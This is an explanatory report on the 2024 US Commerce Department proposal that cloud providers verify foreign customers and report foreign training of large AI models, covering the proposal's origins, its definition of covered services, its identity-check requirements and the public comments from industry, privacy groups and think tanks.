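# How cloud providers answered the 2024 US proposal to make them identify foreign customers and report AI training

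## Where the proposed rule came from and who commented on it

On 29 January 2024 the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure over the internet. The rule would have required them to verify who their foreign customers were and to report to the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model of a kind that could help with hacking. BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and received about 500, from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, trade associations, privacy groups, research centers and others. Nearly all the industry bodies wanted BIS to change the text heavily or start over.

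### Rented computers, bank-style checks and federal rulemaking

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the most basic way for an organization to rent computing power instead of buying its own servers. *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Regulation of IaaS Providers* (2021), an alert from the law firm Jones Day, describes IaaS providers as companies that offer processing, storage, networks or similar basic resources. Customers load their own choice of operating system and programs.

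Two other kinds of cloud service leave the customer less freedom. The Software Alliance, a trade association, described platform as a service (PaaS) as a service that customers buy mainly to use the provider's own software tools, on machines the provider usually controls (BSA, 2024). Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application that people reach over the internet, such as web mail or a payroll program. IaaS customers, by contrast, can run a password-cracking tool or a program that trains an AI model as easily as they can run an online shop. The provider bills for the machines and may know little about what runs on them. Eleven associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote in a joint letter that IaaS providers do not readily have access to facts such as a customer's AI training practices (CCIA, 2024).

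Know your customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who a customer is before serving it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, traced the idea to anti-money-laundering laws, which require banks to verify their customers' identities (ITIF, 2021). When a US bank opens an account for a person, it collects a name, address, date of birth and identification number, checks them against documents or databases, and keeps the records. For most companies, it must also identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the business and one person who controls it. Banks call their written procedures for identifying customers a customer identification program (CIP), and the Commerce Department adopted both the idea and the term. The department's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (Bureau of Industry and Security,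 2024), cites other industries' KYC rules as a precedent.

Cloud companies did not already identify customers the way banks did, though. Commenters had told Commerce in 2021 that providers collected no uniform set of data at sign-up and normally required only an email address and a means of payment.

Federal agencies in the United States mostly make rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues a final rule. The draft binds nobody until then, as the law firm Steptoe noted about the 2024 text in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. Courts can strike down a final rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so lawyers usually write comments for a future judge as well as for the agency. Sometimes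 an agency first publishes an advance notice that asks questions and contains no draft rule, as Commerce did in 2021.

### Two executive orders with different worries

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Its main legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The order relied on the emergency President Obama had declared over malicious hacking in April 2015, so Trump did not need to declare a new one.

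The order addressed foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. The U.S. Department of Commerce's advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), describes how hackers obtain accounts with American providers, use the rented servers to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, then destroy the evidence and move to another service. Investigators who want to follow them need to know who opened the account, but the provider may have no useful record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), notes that hackers can also buy American service through foreign resellers who might not track identity at all, which leaves law enforcement with little to obtain by court order.

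Section 1 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers and keep records on them. The rules had to limit third parties' access to those records and avoid an undue burden on providers. The Secretary could exempt a provider, or a type of account or customer, that followed good security practices to deter abuse.

Section 2 of the order allowed the Secretary to impose "special measures" after consulting other departments and making either of two findings. The first was that a particular foreign person had a pattern of using American IaaS for malicious activity, or of offering it to others who did. The second was that a foreign jurisdiction had a significant number of such people. The Secretary could then forbid providers to serve the persons concerned, or set conditions on their accounts. Under the second finding, a customer with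 a clean record could lose its account because of what others in the same country had done. Before acting, the Secretary had to weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitive position, as well as the effects on national security, investigations and foreign policy.

President Biden signed the second order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023 (President Trump revoked it in January 2025). Two short provisions of this long order on AI concerned cloud providers. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose that providers report whenever a foreign person used their service to train a large AI model whose "potential capabilities" could be used for hacking or other malicious activity online. The report had to give at least the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run, the computing process by which a model learns from data. The Commerce Secretary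 would define the technical conditions that made a model reportable, and the order set a provisional threshold of computing power until then.

The other addition concerned foreign resellers, the non-US firms that hold an IaaS account to resell the service. An American provider would have to bar a reseller from selling its service unless the reseller sent it the same reports on AI training. Section 4.2(d) also made the provider responsible for ensuring that resellers verified the identities of their own foreign customers.

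Commerce combined both orders in a single proposal, though they fit together awkwardly. BSA objected that the first order deals with misuse of rented servers, while the second reaches legitimate customers who are training a model. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), were more sympathetic to the project but found a related fault. They wrote that BIS had explained how lax sign-up helps hackers, but not why the government should monitor the training of AI models in particular. The notice supports this criticism, at least in its opening statement of the problem, which has several sentences about hackers who move between servers and one about AI models that "can assist or automate" an attack.

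### The first round, in 2021

Commerce began work on the first order well before AI became part of the proposal. It published its advance notice on 24 September 2021 and gave the public a month to comment. Several of its questions raised issues that were later disputed. The department asked whether providers could check foreigners without, in practice, checking every customer. It also asked whether providers collected information on the actual users behind resellers, and how European and Californian privacy law would affect the records. On enforcement, it asked whether it should audit providers periodically or only after someone had traced an attack to a particular company.

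BIS summarized the twenty-one comments in the 2024 notice without naming the commenters. They disagreed on how broadly to define an IaaS provider. Some wanted the definition to cover as much malicious activity as possible, while others wanted it to exclude PaaS and SaaS. Most expected substantial compliance costs. Some argued that capable hackers would get around identity checks whatever the rule required, and others that the special measures would push foreign customers to providers headquartered abroad. Another group hoped the rule would restore law enforcement's access to internet domain registry records, which have been harder to get since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect.

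BIS also reported that commenters "generally supported" verifying the identity of all prospective customers, but filings from two of the largest providers seem at odds with this. According to *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*, an article in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity, Microsoft and Google Cloud asked Commerce to pull back from the plan, arguing that their existing measures against abuse already met the government's aims. Microsoft cited the attackers' sophistication and was uneasy about relying on providers to verify national identity. The support may have come from smaller firms or from outside the industry, but BIS's summary doesn't identify its source.

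Some of the 2021 comments shaped the proposal. Many commenters had hoped that firms following good practice could avoid the compliance costs, and BIS wrote a procedure to allow this. BIS also let the required checks vary with a provider's size, complexity and risk. It drew on the Treasury Department's sanctions procedures for the special measures, as some commenters had suggested. BIS kept the basic duty to verify foreign customers, which it had limited room to change because the President had ordered it.

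### What the 2024 text would have required

Under the proposed rule, an American IaaS provider would have had to run a CIP, certify it to Commerce every year, and make sure its foreign resellers ran one too. It would also have had to report dealings with foreign persons that could result in the training of a covered AI model. Commerce could have exempted providers with an approved abuse deterrence program (ADP) from the CIP requirement, and could have imposed special measures. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*, a provider would have committed a violation if it failed to set up a CIP or to report a training transaction it knew or should have known about. IEEPA sets the maximum penalties. The civil limit is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.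 The criminal limit for willful violations is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

### Who filed in 2024

The law firm Akin Gump counted 522 submissions in *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). A month later, the reporter Sara Friedman put the number at "nearly 500" in Inside Cybersecurity (*BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*, 2024). The government's website distinguishes comments received from comments posted, which may explain the difference. Both figures are more than twenty times the number of comments submitted in 2021.

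Two hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) filed their own comments. Amazon Web Services argued that the rule would not achieve its aims and would even harm national security. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company feared customers would leave for foreign clouds or less secure on-premises machines, and that compliance would divert resources from work that does stop abuse. Microsoft conceded more than it had in its 2021 request to walk the plan back, and argued instead about how KYC should be designed. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that it asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and aim the checks where they would do the most good.

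It is unclear whether Google, Oracle or IBM also filed individually in 2024. BSA represented Oracle and IBM, which its filing lists as members alongside Microsoft. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represented many smaller hosts. Its members include web hosts, data centers and domain registrars, and *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of them as small or medium-sized businesses. The coalition was one of the harshest critics on the docket. It called the proposal procedurally and substantively defective and saw no evidence that it would work.

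The signatories of the joint letter were the Alliance for Digital Innovation, CCIA, the Cyber Threat Alliance, the Cybersecurity Coalition, the Information Technology Industry Council, i2Coalition, the National Foreign Trade Council, the Software & Information Industry Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, and two groups representing Japanese electronics firms and German business. The Japanese and German signatures show that business groups from allied countries had taken notice. At least four of the signatories also filed their own comments, so the docket holds fewer independent commenters than the number of filings suggests. CCIA (2024) warned in its own filing that Commerce risked exceeding the authority Congress had given it, an argument that would matter most in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) went beyond the proposed rule and recommended that the government revise or rescind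 Order 13984 itself.

Much of the industry's case relied on one outside authority, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. The committee had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure, and it recommended abuse deterrence programs instead. Its finding deserves some weight because it exists to advise the White House on this kind of question. But its members are senior executives from the communications and technology industries, so they have a stake in a rule for their own sector.

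Among other industry groups, the US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents American companies doing business with China, warned that the data collection could cause firms to breach contracts and local privacy law. NetChoice (2024), an association of online businesses, opposed AI-specific regulation in general and wanted the government to enforce existing laws instead.

Privacy and consumer groups had less to say about trade. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) wrote as an organization that has long defended the privacy of communications and metadata, the data about who contacted whom and when, against unwarranted government access. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics, raised concerns about the collection and disclosure of user information in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure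 as a Service* (2024). The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, made the most concrete complaint for ordinary users. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk*, it expressed concern for people who run their own online services, servers and virtual machines.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, took a middle position in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024). It doubted that identifying customers would deter much abuse, but it saw promise in the abuse deterrence program (ADP) and asked BIS to specify the program's minimum contents.

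Fewer commenters supported the rule outright, and even they wanted changes. CSET's analysts called customer identification an important step despite its limits. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in its *Comment on the Commerce Department's Proposed Cloud Computing Rules* (2024) that the rule was too weak because BIS would mostly be reading companies' written policies, with few means of finding out whether anyone followed them. It wanted each provider to submit a small random sample of real customer cases every year. Copyright holders wanted a broader rule for reasons that had little to do with espionage. RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024) reported that they asked Commerce to include domain registrars and registries, and ideally to require those companies to take down pirate sites.

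| Commenter | Kind of body | Main request or objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services | Hyperscaler | Clarify a rule it considered ineffective (Friedman) |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | Collect less data and target the checks (Friedman) |
| BSA | Software trade association | Handle the two orders separately; no criminal penalties |
| CCIA | Technology trade association | Rethink the CIP, the exemption process and AI reporting |
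| i2Coalition | Association of hosts, data centers and registrars | Reconsider the whole rule |
| Joint letter (CCIA) | Eleven associations | Favor the ADP over the CIP; split off AI reporting |
| USCBC | Association of US firms active in China | Rule too broad and unclear |
| ITIF (on the 2021 notice) | Think tank | Identity checks are complex and create new risks |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Civil-liberties group | Wrote as a defender of privacy against unwarranted government access |
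| Global Network Initiative | Alliance of companies and civil society | Concern over collecting and disclosing user data |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Think tank | Make the ADP route workable |
| Consumer Choice Center | Consumer advocacy group | Opposed the rule as written |
| Feldgoise and Dohmen (CSET) | University research center | Adopt the CIP now; hold AI reporting until allies join |
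| Center for AI Policy | AI safety advocacy group | Check that the programs work; widen AI reporting |

BSA, the eleven associations and the CSET analysts all asked Commerce to take the AI provisions out of the rule and deal with them separately. CSET wanted the identity checks to go ahead in the meantime, while the associations had little faith in those checks and hoped that a second proceeding would leave time to rework the AI reporting. BSA viewed KYC for AI more favourably than the CIP as drafted, and thought such checks could play "an important role" if the government limited them to the most capable models.

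## Which cloud services the rule would have covered

Every duty in the proposed rule fell on companies that offer an "IaaS product", so the definition of that term determined who would have had to check customers and report AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the definition from Executive Order 13984 and put it in section 7.301. It also explained the definition in the preamble, the commentary that precedes the legal text. That explanation is broader than the definition.

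### The test in section 7.301

The rule would have covered any product or service, including free trials, that provided "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and with which the customer was "able to deploy and run software that is not predefined", such as an operating system or an application. This applied whether or not the provider helped to maintain the system, and whether the customer got a whole machine or a share of one.

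The first condition excludes little, since nearly every online service stores or processes something for its users, so the rule's coverage depends mostly on the second. The words "able to" make the customer's actual use irrelevant. A server rented to display family photographs would meet the second condition because the customer could run an attack tool on it. "Deploy and run" suggests that the customer's program must execute on the provider's machines, so keeping a program in an online folder should not count. The rule defines neither "software" nor "predefined". The natural reading is that the provider has not fixed in advance which programs the customer may run, but it is unclear how much choice the customer needs.

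The wording resembles an older definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) distinguishes infrastructure (IaaS), platform (PaaS) and software (SaaS) services. It says infrastructure customers can run "arbitrary software", as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. The order's phrase "not predefined" is arguably broader. A platform that accepts customers' programs only in certain programming languages cannot run arbitrary software, but it does run software that the provider did not define. The order's wording might therefore treat as IaaS a platform that NIST would classify as PaaS.

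A sentence in section 7.301 of the proposed rule could distinguish infrastructure as a service (IaaS) from platform as a service (PaaS). It describes a customer who controls "the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications", and PaaS customers usually don't control the operating system. CTA (2024), the trade association for consumer technology companies, read this control as a requirement for a service to count as IaaS. But the sentence includes the word "typically", so it may only describe the usual case.

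### How the preamble stretches it

BIS wrote that an "expansive definition" would let the rule cover a broad range of products that foreign hackers can use to attack the United States or Americans. It said the definition includes every service whose customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" and contracts with someone else for access to it. That description omits the software test, so web mail would fit it.

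The preamble names three kinds of service as included: content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of a website on servers around the world so that pages load faster; proxy services, which pass traffic between a user and the rest of the internet; and domain name resolution, which translates a web address into the numerical address that computers use. BIS left out domain name registration, in which a customer reserves a name, because a registrar does not provide the customer with computing resources.

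BIS had some basis for treating registration and resolution differently, since resolution needs servers to answer a query whenever someone looks up a site. But this difference concerns only the first condition, and a resolution service does not ordinarily let its customers run programs either. The rule defines a customer as someone who contracts for an account, so a public resolver, which anyone can use without signing up, would have nobody to identify. The rule could have affected companies that host domain records for account holders, but BIS did not say which kind of company it meant.

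Only section 7.301 would have become binding law, but a provider facing IEEPA penalties could hardly have ignored the agency's explanation of it. The table applies both the section and the explanation to five services.

| Service | Section 7.301 | Preamble | Do they agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented virtual server | In: the text names virtual private servers | In | Yes |
| Content delivery network | Out, unless customers can run programs on its servers | In, by name | No |
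| Virtual private network (VPN) | Out: customers only choose settings | Probably in, as a kind of proxy | Probably not |
| Blog host | Out if customers only write posts; in if they can install programs | In, on the hardware sentence | Only for the freer kind |
| Managed AI training platform | In if customers bring their own training code; doubtful if they only upload data | In, on the hardware sentence | Only for the freer kind |

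i2Coalition made the case for the second and third rows. CDN customers choose which content to copy, and if that content includes an application, it serves the website's visitors. A VPN encrypts a person's traffic and sends it through another server, and its customers choose little beyond the server's location. The argument about CDNs is sound for plain copying of web pages, but some networks also let customers run small programs on those servers. Those products would pass the test in section 7.301.

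The last row is even more surprising given BIS's own examples of reportable AI training. In two of them, an American company trains a model for a foreign company, which deploys no software. In one of these, the machines are in a third company's building, and BIS makes the company that does the training responsible for the report. Yet the reporting duty applies to IaaS providers, and a firm that trains a model to order doesn't obviously offer an IaaS product. BIS seems to have intended to cover more companies than its definition describes.

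### Whether the definition has an edge

i2Coalition argued that no coherent line separates the services inside the definition from those outside it. If storing and transmitting a customer's code is enough to make a CDN an IaaS product, the same reasoning takes in email, messaging and online storage. The coalition also called registration and resolution functionally connected, and it took BIS's widely differing estimates of the number of affected firms as a further sign of confusion. At a minimum, it wanted precise definitions of "software" and "predefined".

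The Consumer Technology Association thought the proposed rule excluded content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to say so expressly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) objected that including these services would regulate the transmission of information, and that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act limits the government's power to do that. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) concluded that the definition covered essentially any cloud service.

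The rule's text contradicts its preamble, and i2Coalition was right to point this out. Some of its examples are weaker, such as its suggestion that the rule might cover websites where visitors type comments. A visitor who types a comment does not run software on anyone's server. The coalition itself rejected such readings, but it feared that cautious companies would adopt them to avoid penalties. That is plausible for a small host without lawyers, though better drafting could have prevented most of the problem.

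CTA feared that BIS might treat blockchain networks as "unmanaged" products. In these networks, many independent computers maintain a shared transaction record, and no central body could check customers. The proposed rule partly addresses this concern because it ties identity checks to accounts, which it defines as formal business relationships, and an open network has none with its users. A company that sells access to blockchain machines would have more reason to worry.

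### Platform and software services

BSA said section 7.301 already appeared to exclude PaaS and SaaS, because customers of both use something the provider has predefined. It wanted BIS to add a sentence excluding them by name. BSA argued that hackers pose little risk when they can only use predefined software, that reports from these providers would have limited value, and that an explicit exclusion would protect American firms against European and Asian competitors.

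This reading is fair for SaaS, because a payroll program remains the provider's program whatever the customer types into it. PaaS is harder. The provider predefines the platform, but under NIST's definition customers deploy applications they have created or acquired, and section 7.301 lists applications among the software that counts. BSA was therefore asking for more than a clarification for at least some of its members' products.

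BSA's wording would also have created new disputes about which services were covered. It excluded platforms that customers buy "primarily" to use the provider's own tools, but many cloud products combine such tools with rented machines. BIS could have pointed companies to separate NIST guidance on how to sort services into the three categories. Or it could have kept a broad definition and used the order's power to exempt particular types of account, dealing with low-risk products one at a time.

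### The case for breadth

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major film studios, argued in the 2021 round that the definition was too narrow. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* reports that it wanted the rule to cover web hosts, reverse proxies (which stand in front of a website and can hide where it is hosted), content delivery networks, domain name servers, services that protect against flooding attacks, registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The MPA said this was needed because operators of pirate sites "almost always misrepresent their identity" to their providers. It also asked for checks on American customers, a way for outsiders to report false identities, and the closure of accounts whose holders did not correct them.

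Much of that list falls outside section 7.301, because an advertising network or payment processor does not rent out machines on which customers run software. The MPA's purpose also differed from the order's. The rule defines malicious cyber-enabled activities as those that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems and information, which streaming a pirated film doesn't obviously do.

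Piracy and hacking sometimes overlap. C-IP2's *The Dangerous Combination of Content Theft and Malware* (2016) describes a Digital Citizens Alliance report, which found that one in three pirate sites exposed visitors to malware and that the sites' operators, usually overseas, relied on North American hosting companies. The report also criticized domestic companies that run content delivery networks (CDNs). These findings support requiring hosts to check their customers' identities, but section 7.301 would largely have covered hosts anyway. They give weaker support for covering every CDN, and they concern infected home computers more than attacks on critical infrastructure.

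The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center, offered an economic argument instead. It argued that providers may check customers too little if left alone, because they may not bear the harm that anonymous accounts cause others. It suggested that the government, including Congress, consider wider identity duties for business customers. This argument supports writing a broader law, but does little to justify BIS in reading a test about software to cover proxies.

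BIS had a better case for covering proxies and VPNs than its drafting suggests. i2Coalition itself quoted the President's telecommunications advisory committee as finding that "most malicious actors route their cyber activities through at least one intermediary". The coalition cited this to show that identity checks would fail, but it also suggests that the industry's narrower definition would have left out services that can help hackers hide.

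The size of the gap is unclear. Many intermediaries are machines that hackers have hijacked, which no definition of rented services would cover. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that took over routers, modems and security cameras. i2Coalition pointed out that nobody had reliable data on which products attackers abuse, or how often. BIS gave no such data for the services it added, and BSA gave none to support its claim that platform and software services carry little risk.

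### What the exclusion would do to AI reporting

BSA's exclusion would also have exempted products from the AI training reports, because the rule used one definition for both the reports and the identity checks. Managed training platforms fit BSA's description of PaaS rather well, because customers come for the provider's training tools and the provider controls the underlying machines. With the exclusion, a foreign company could have used one to train an otherwise reportable model without triggering a report.

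Excluding platform services from the rule would probably still have left most of the very largest training runs covered. Developers at that scale generally want control over their own software and rent clusters of machines directly, which counts as infrastructure as a service (IaaS) under any definition. But a provider could have avoided the rule by adding management tools to a cluster and selling it as a platform, even if the customer ran much the same training on the same chips. The amount of computing power therefore matters more for AI reporting than the category of service.

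BSA also asked BIS to separate the AI reporting from the hacking provisions and to require it only when a foreign customer gained access to a very large, defined amount of computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. Customers would file the reports themselves, and providers would check that they had done so. A separate AI rule like this could have left out small servers, web hosts and VPNs. It could also have covered managed platforms above the threshold, provided that BIS did not apply BSA's proposed PaaS exclusion to it.

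Other associations suggested further limits. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wanted to exclude fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and to cover only use that actually results in the training of a large model. The joint letter from eleven associations, published by CCIA (2024), suggested limiting reports to countries of concern. SIIA also wanted to separate the AI provisions from the hacking provisions because government and industry had discussed the latter for years and had a formal study to draw on, while the thinking on AI was much less developed.

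Splitting the rule into two proceedings would have let BIS write a definition suited to each problem. A hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so a rule against hacking has to cover small accounts that an AI rule can safely exclude. But an AI rule would still have needed a way to establish which large customers were foreign. Executive Order 14110 also required Commerce to make IaaS providers submit the reports, so BSA's plan to shift that duty to customers might have required a new order from the President.

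## Checking the identity of foreign customers

Section 7.302 of the proposed rule required each provider's customer identification program (CIP) to explain how the provider would tell American customers from foreign ones, what information it would ask foreign customers for, how it would check that information, and what it would do if a check failed.

### Who counts as foreign

The provider first had to determine whether a potential customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the term to include American citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under American law, and anyone located in the United States. The term therefore covers both a French student in Boston and an American living in Paris.

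A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The rule does not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons. It still applies to a Delaware company if a non-U.S. person in São Paulo owns half the shares.

The proposal required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person, but BIS did not explain how much diligence was reasonable.

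### A company with four owners

The provider had to obtain a minimum set of data from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. This included their name, address, email address and telephone number, the places from which they would use the service, and the means and source of payment. It also included the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which they logged in, with the date and time of each login.

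BIS left out national identification numbers because it concluded from public comments that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Dates of birth are not on the list either. Banks collect both, and without them a provider would have more trouble telling apart two people with the same name.

Suppose a Portuguese software company wants to rent servers. It has four shareholders and a director who runs the business but owns none of it, and all five are foreigners living abroad.

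| Who | Share | Beneficial owner? | Minimum data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | – | No, it is the customer | All business names, principal place of business, places of use, country of organization, names of beneficial owners, payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses and login times |
| Shareholder A | 40% | Yes | Full legal name, home or business address, places of use, payment details, email, telephone, IP addresses and login times |
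| Shareholder B | 30% | Yes | Same as A |
| Shareholder C | 20% | No | None |
| Shareholder D | 10% | No | None |
| Director | 0% | Yes, through substantial control | Same as A |

The provider would have to identify and verify the company and three people. The people it had to check could change without anyone new joining the business. If C bought half of D's shares, C would reach 25 percent and become a beneficial owner. C would also qualify by gaining control of D's shares, for instance through an agreement to vote them. Under its CIP, the provider would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners and recheck the information from time to time itself.

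If A, which owns 40 percent of the customer, is a holding company, the provider would have to find out who owns A, because a beneficial owner must be an individual. Someone who owns 60 percent of A has an indirect stake of 24 percent in the customer (0.6 × 0.4), just under the limit. But that person probably controls A and therefore its whole 40 percent stake, which is over the limit. BIS didn't explain how to calculate ownership in such cases. i2Coalition wrote that providers rarely if ever ask customers about beneficial owners, and that even for listed companies the public information covers only direct shareholders.

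The rule also required data that shareholders may not have. B, for example, would have no IP addresses or payment details to give if B never logged in or paid a bill. The rule required providers to obtain all the data by the time an account opened, when it would have no login history. BIS probably meant providers to record logins as they happened, since the text connects the IP addresses with "ongoing verification".

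Banks need to name only one person who controls a company, but the proposed rule set no such limit for cloud providers, so a finance chief or a founder with special voting rights might have counted as well as a director. BIS asked commenters what "substantial control" should mean.

### Verification and the "reasonable belief" standard

A provider could verify identities with documents, such as passports or company registration papers, by other means, or both. If it used documents, its CIP would have to list the ones it accepted and explain how it would check that they were valid. If it used other methods, such as comparison with a commercial database, the CIP would have to describe them. If the provider still could not establish who was behind a company, it would ask for more information about individuals, such as the people who signed for the account.

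The checks had to let the provider form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer. A provider could meet this standard and still be deceived. The checks also had to be "risk-based", so a provider could treat a small trial account differently from a large cluster of machines.

i2Coalition objected that BIS had listed the risks to consider without saying how much checking each level of risk required. A company renting out tiny servers could not tell whether a light check would be lawful. The coalition wanted criteria based on factors such as computing power and the likelihood of misuse. This is a fair complaint. Banks work under much the same "reasonable belief" standard, but they also have supervisors who examine them and issue guidance, and cloud companies had nothing similar.

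For failed checks, the CIP also had to specify when the provider would refuse or close an account and how a legitimate customer could seek redress. It had to cover what a customer could do while the provider was still checking, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. Allowing any use during checks is hard to reconcile with another clause, which required verification before the account opened. BIS asked commenters whether it should allow access before verification was complete.

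The answer matters because attackers work quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move beyond the first system they had compromised, and that the fastest took two minutes. Those figures describe movement inside a victim's network, but they suggest that a hacker could do a lot of damage with a day of provisional access to a rented server.

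### Records and yearly certificates

Under the proposal, providers would have to keep the customer's identifying information, a copy or description of any documents, the results of the checks, and an explanation of how they had resolved any discrepancies. They would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. BIS chose this period to give law enforcement time to obtain the records if an account came under suspicion.

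The proposal would also have required each provider to file a certification form with Commerce and renew it every year. The provider would have to describe its verification tools and report how many customers it had and how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it had not verified. For each unverified account, it would have to state when it had opened the account, what it was doing to verify the customer, and when it would shut the account off if that failed. It would also have to attest every year that it had reviewed its Customer Identification Program and updated it for new products and threats. A new provider would have to file the form before serving its first foreign customer, while the Bureau of Industry and Security expected existing providers to comply within a year of a final rule.

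### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, a filing on the 2024 proposal, argues that providers would have to check American customers too, because foreigners could avoid the checks by claiming to be American. It adds that without widely available electronic identity cards, staff would have to examine documents by hand, remotely, in many languages. i2Coalition went further and argued that a provider could be certain of complying only if it verified every potential customer and all of their beneficial owners.

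The proposal was inconsistent about what Americans would have to provide. According to the preamble, every CIP had to collect the minimum data from "all prospective customers", though providers would verify only the foreign ones. Section 7.302 required the same data from "any potential foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner". i2Coalition took that phrase to mean everyone, since anyone might turn out to be foreign. It could instead mean only people who say they are foreign or whose details suggest it. Providers would then still need some information from Americans, but could decide what to ask for.

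Section 7.302 also used two different verbs for the same step. One clause exempted an account if the provider "determines" that the customer and its owners are U.S. persons. A later clause exempted it if the provider "verifies" this through the procedures it uses for foreigners. A provider worried about penalties would probably follow the second, stricter clause and so check Americans' documents too.

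The objection is right about collecting information but somewhat overstates the difficulty of verifying it. Every customer would have had to answer questions, and the provider would have had to consider whether the answers were plausible, but due diligence only had to be reasonable. For a cheap server, it might have been enough to check that the card's billing address, the telephone number and the IP address all pointed to the United States. BIS could have removed much of the difficulty by saying that such a check was enough. It seems to have had doubts too, because it asked commenters whether the minimum data would let providers accurately distinguish foreign customers from others.

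The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) had already answered a similar question in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023). The committee found no consistent way to separate foreign from domestic abuse quickly and accurately in routine online business. It also warned that extra requirements for foreigners would give foreign attackers more reason to pose as Americans. The proposed rule would have strengthened that incentive, because an attacker who passed as an American would have escaped all its other checks.

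The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed limiting the Customer Identification Program (CIP) to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allies such as NATO members. This would have spared many honest customers the paperwork. But providers would still have had to determine each customer's country, and an attacker could have falsely claimed to be from an exempt country such as Denmark instead of from the United States.

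### What the advisory committee concluded

The White House asked NSTAC in December 2022 to study how foreign hackers abuse American infrastructure and to look into Commerce's plan for identity checks. A subcommittee took briefings from officials and companies over several months. The full committee approved the report unanimously on 26 September 2023, according to the minutes (NSTAC, *Member Conference Call*, 2023). Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the subcommittee, and Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the committee. Amazon and Microsoft were among the companies that the rule would have affected most.

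NSTAC found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign abuse and warned that they might cause friction with allies. Tan put the main finding more cautiously when he presented the report. According to the minutes, he told members that such requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse, which leaves open that they could help alongside other measures. ITIF cited the report for an "overwhelming conclusion" that the plan would not work, which is stronger than either version. Because ITIF relied heavily on NSTAC, its filing adds little independent support.

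The committee was assessing the plan in Executive Order 13984, which called for national identification numbers. BIS dropped the numbers from its proposal four months later, so the finding does not apply exactly to the 2024 text. The change made the checks less burdensome, but it probably would not have made them more effective.

The committee also admitted that it had little evidence. Nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of policies that try to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones, and it found the overall scale of abuse poorly documented. Government briefers could not say which kinds of abuse concerned them most. Some officials expected identity checks to make the industry more transparent and improve threat monitoring, but one acknowledged having no data on whether the requirement would be useful.

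Its conclusion therefore rests more on expert judgment than on data. But Commerce, which was proposing a new duty, had no better evidence. BIS wrote that it lacked the data to determine the rule's monetary benefits precisely.

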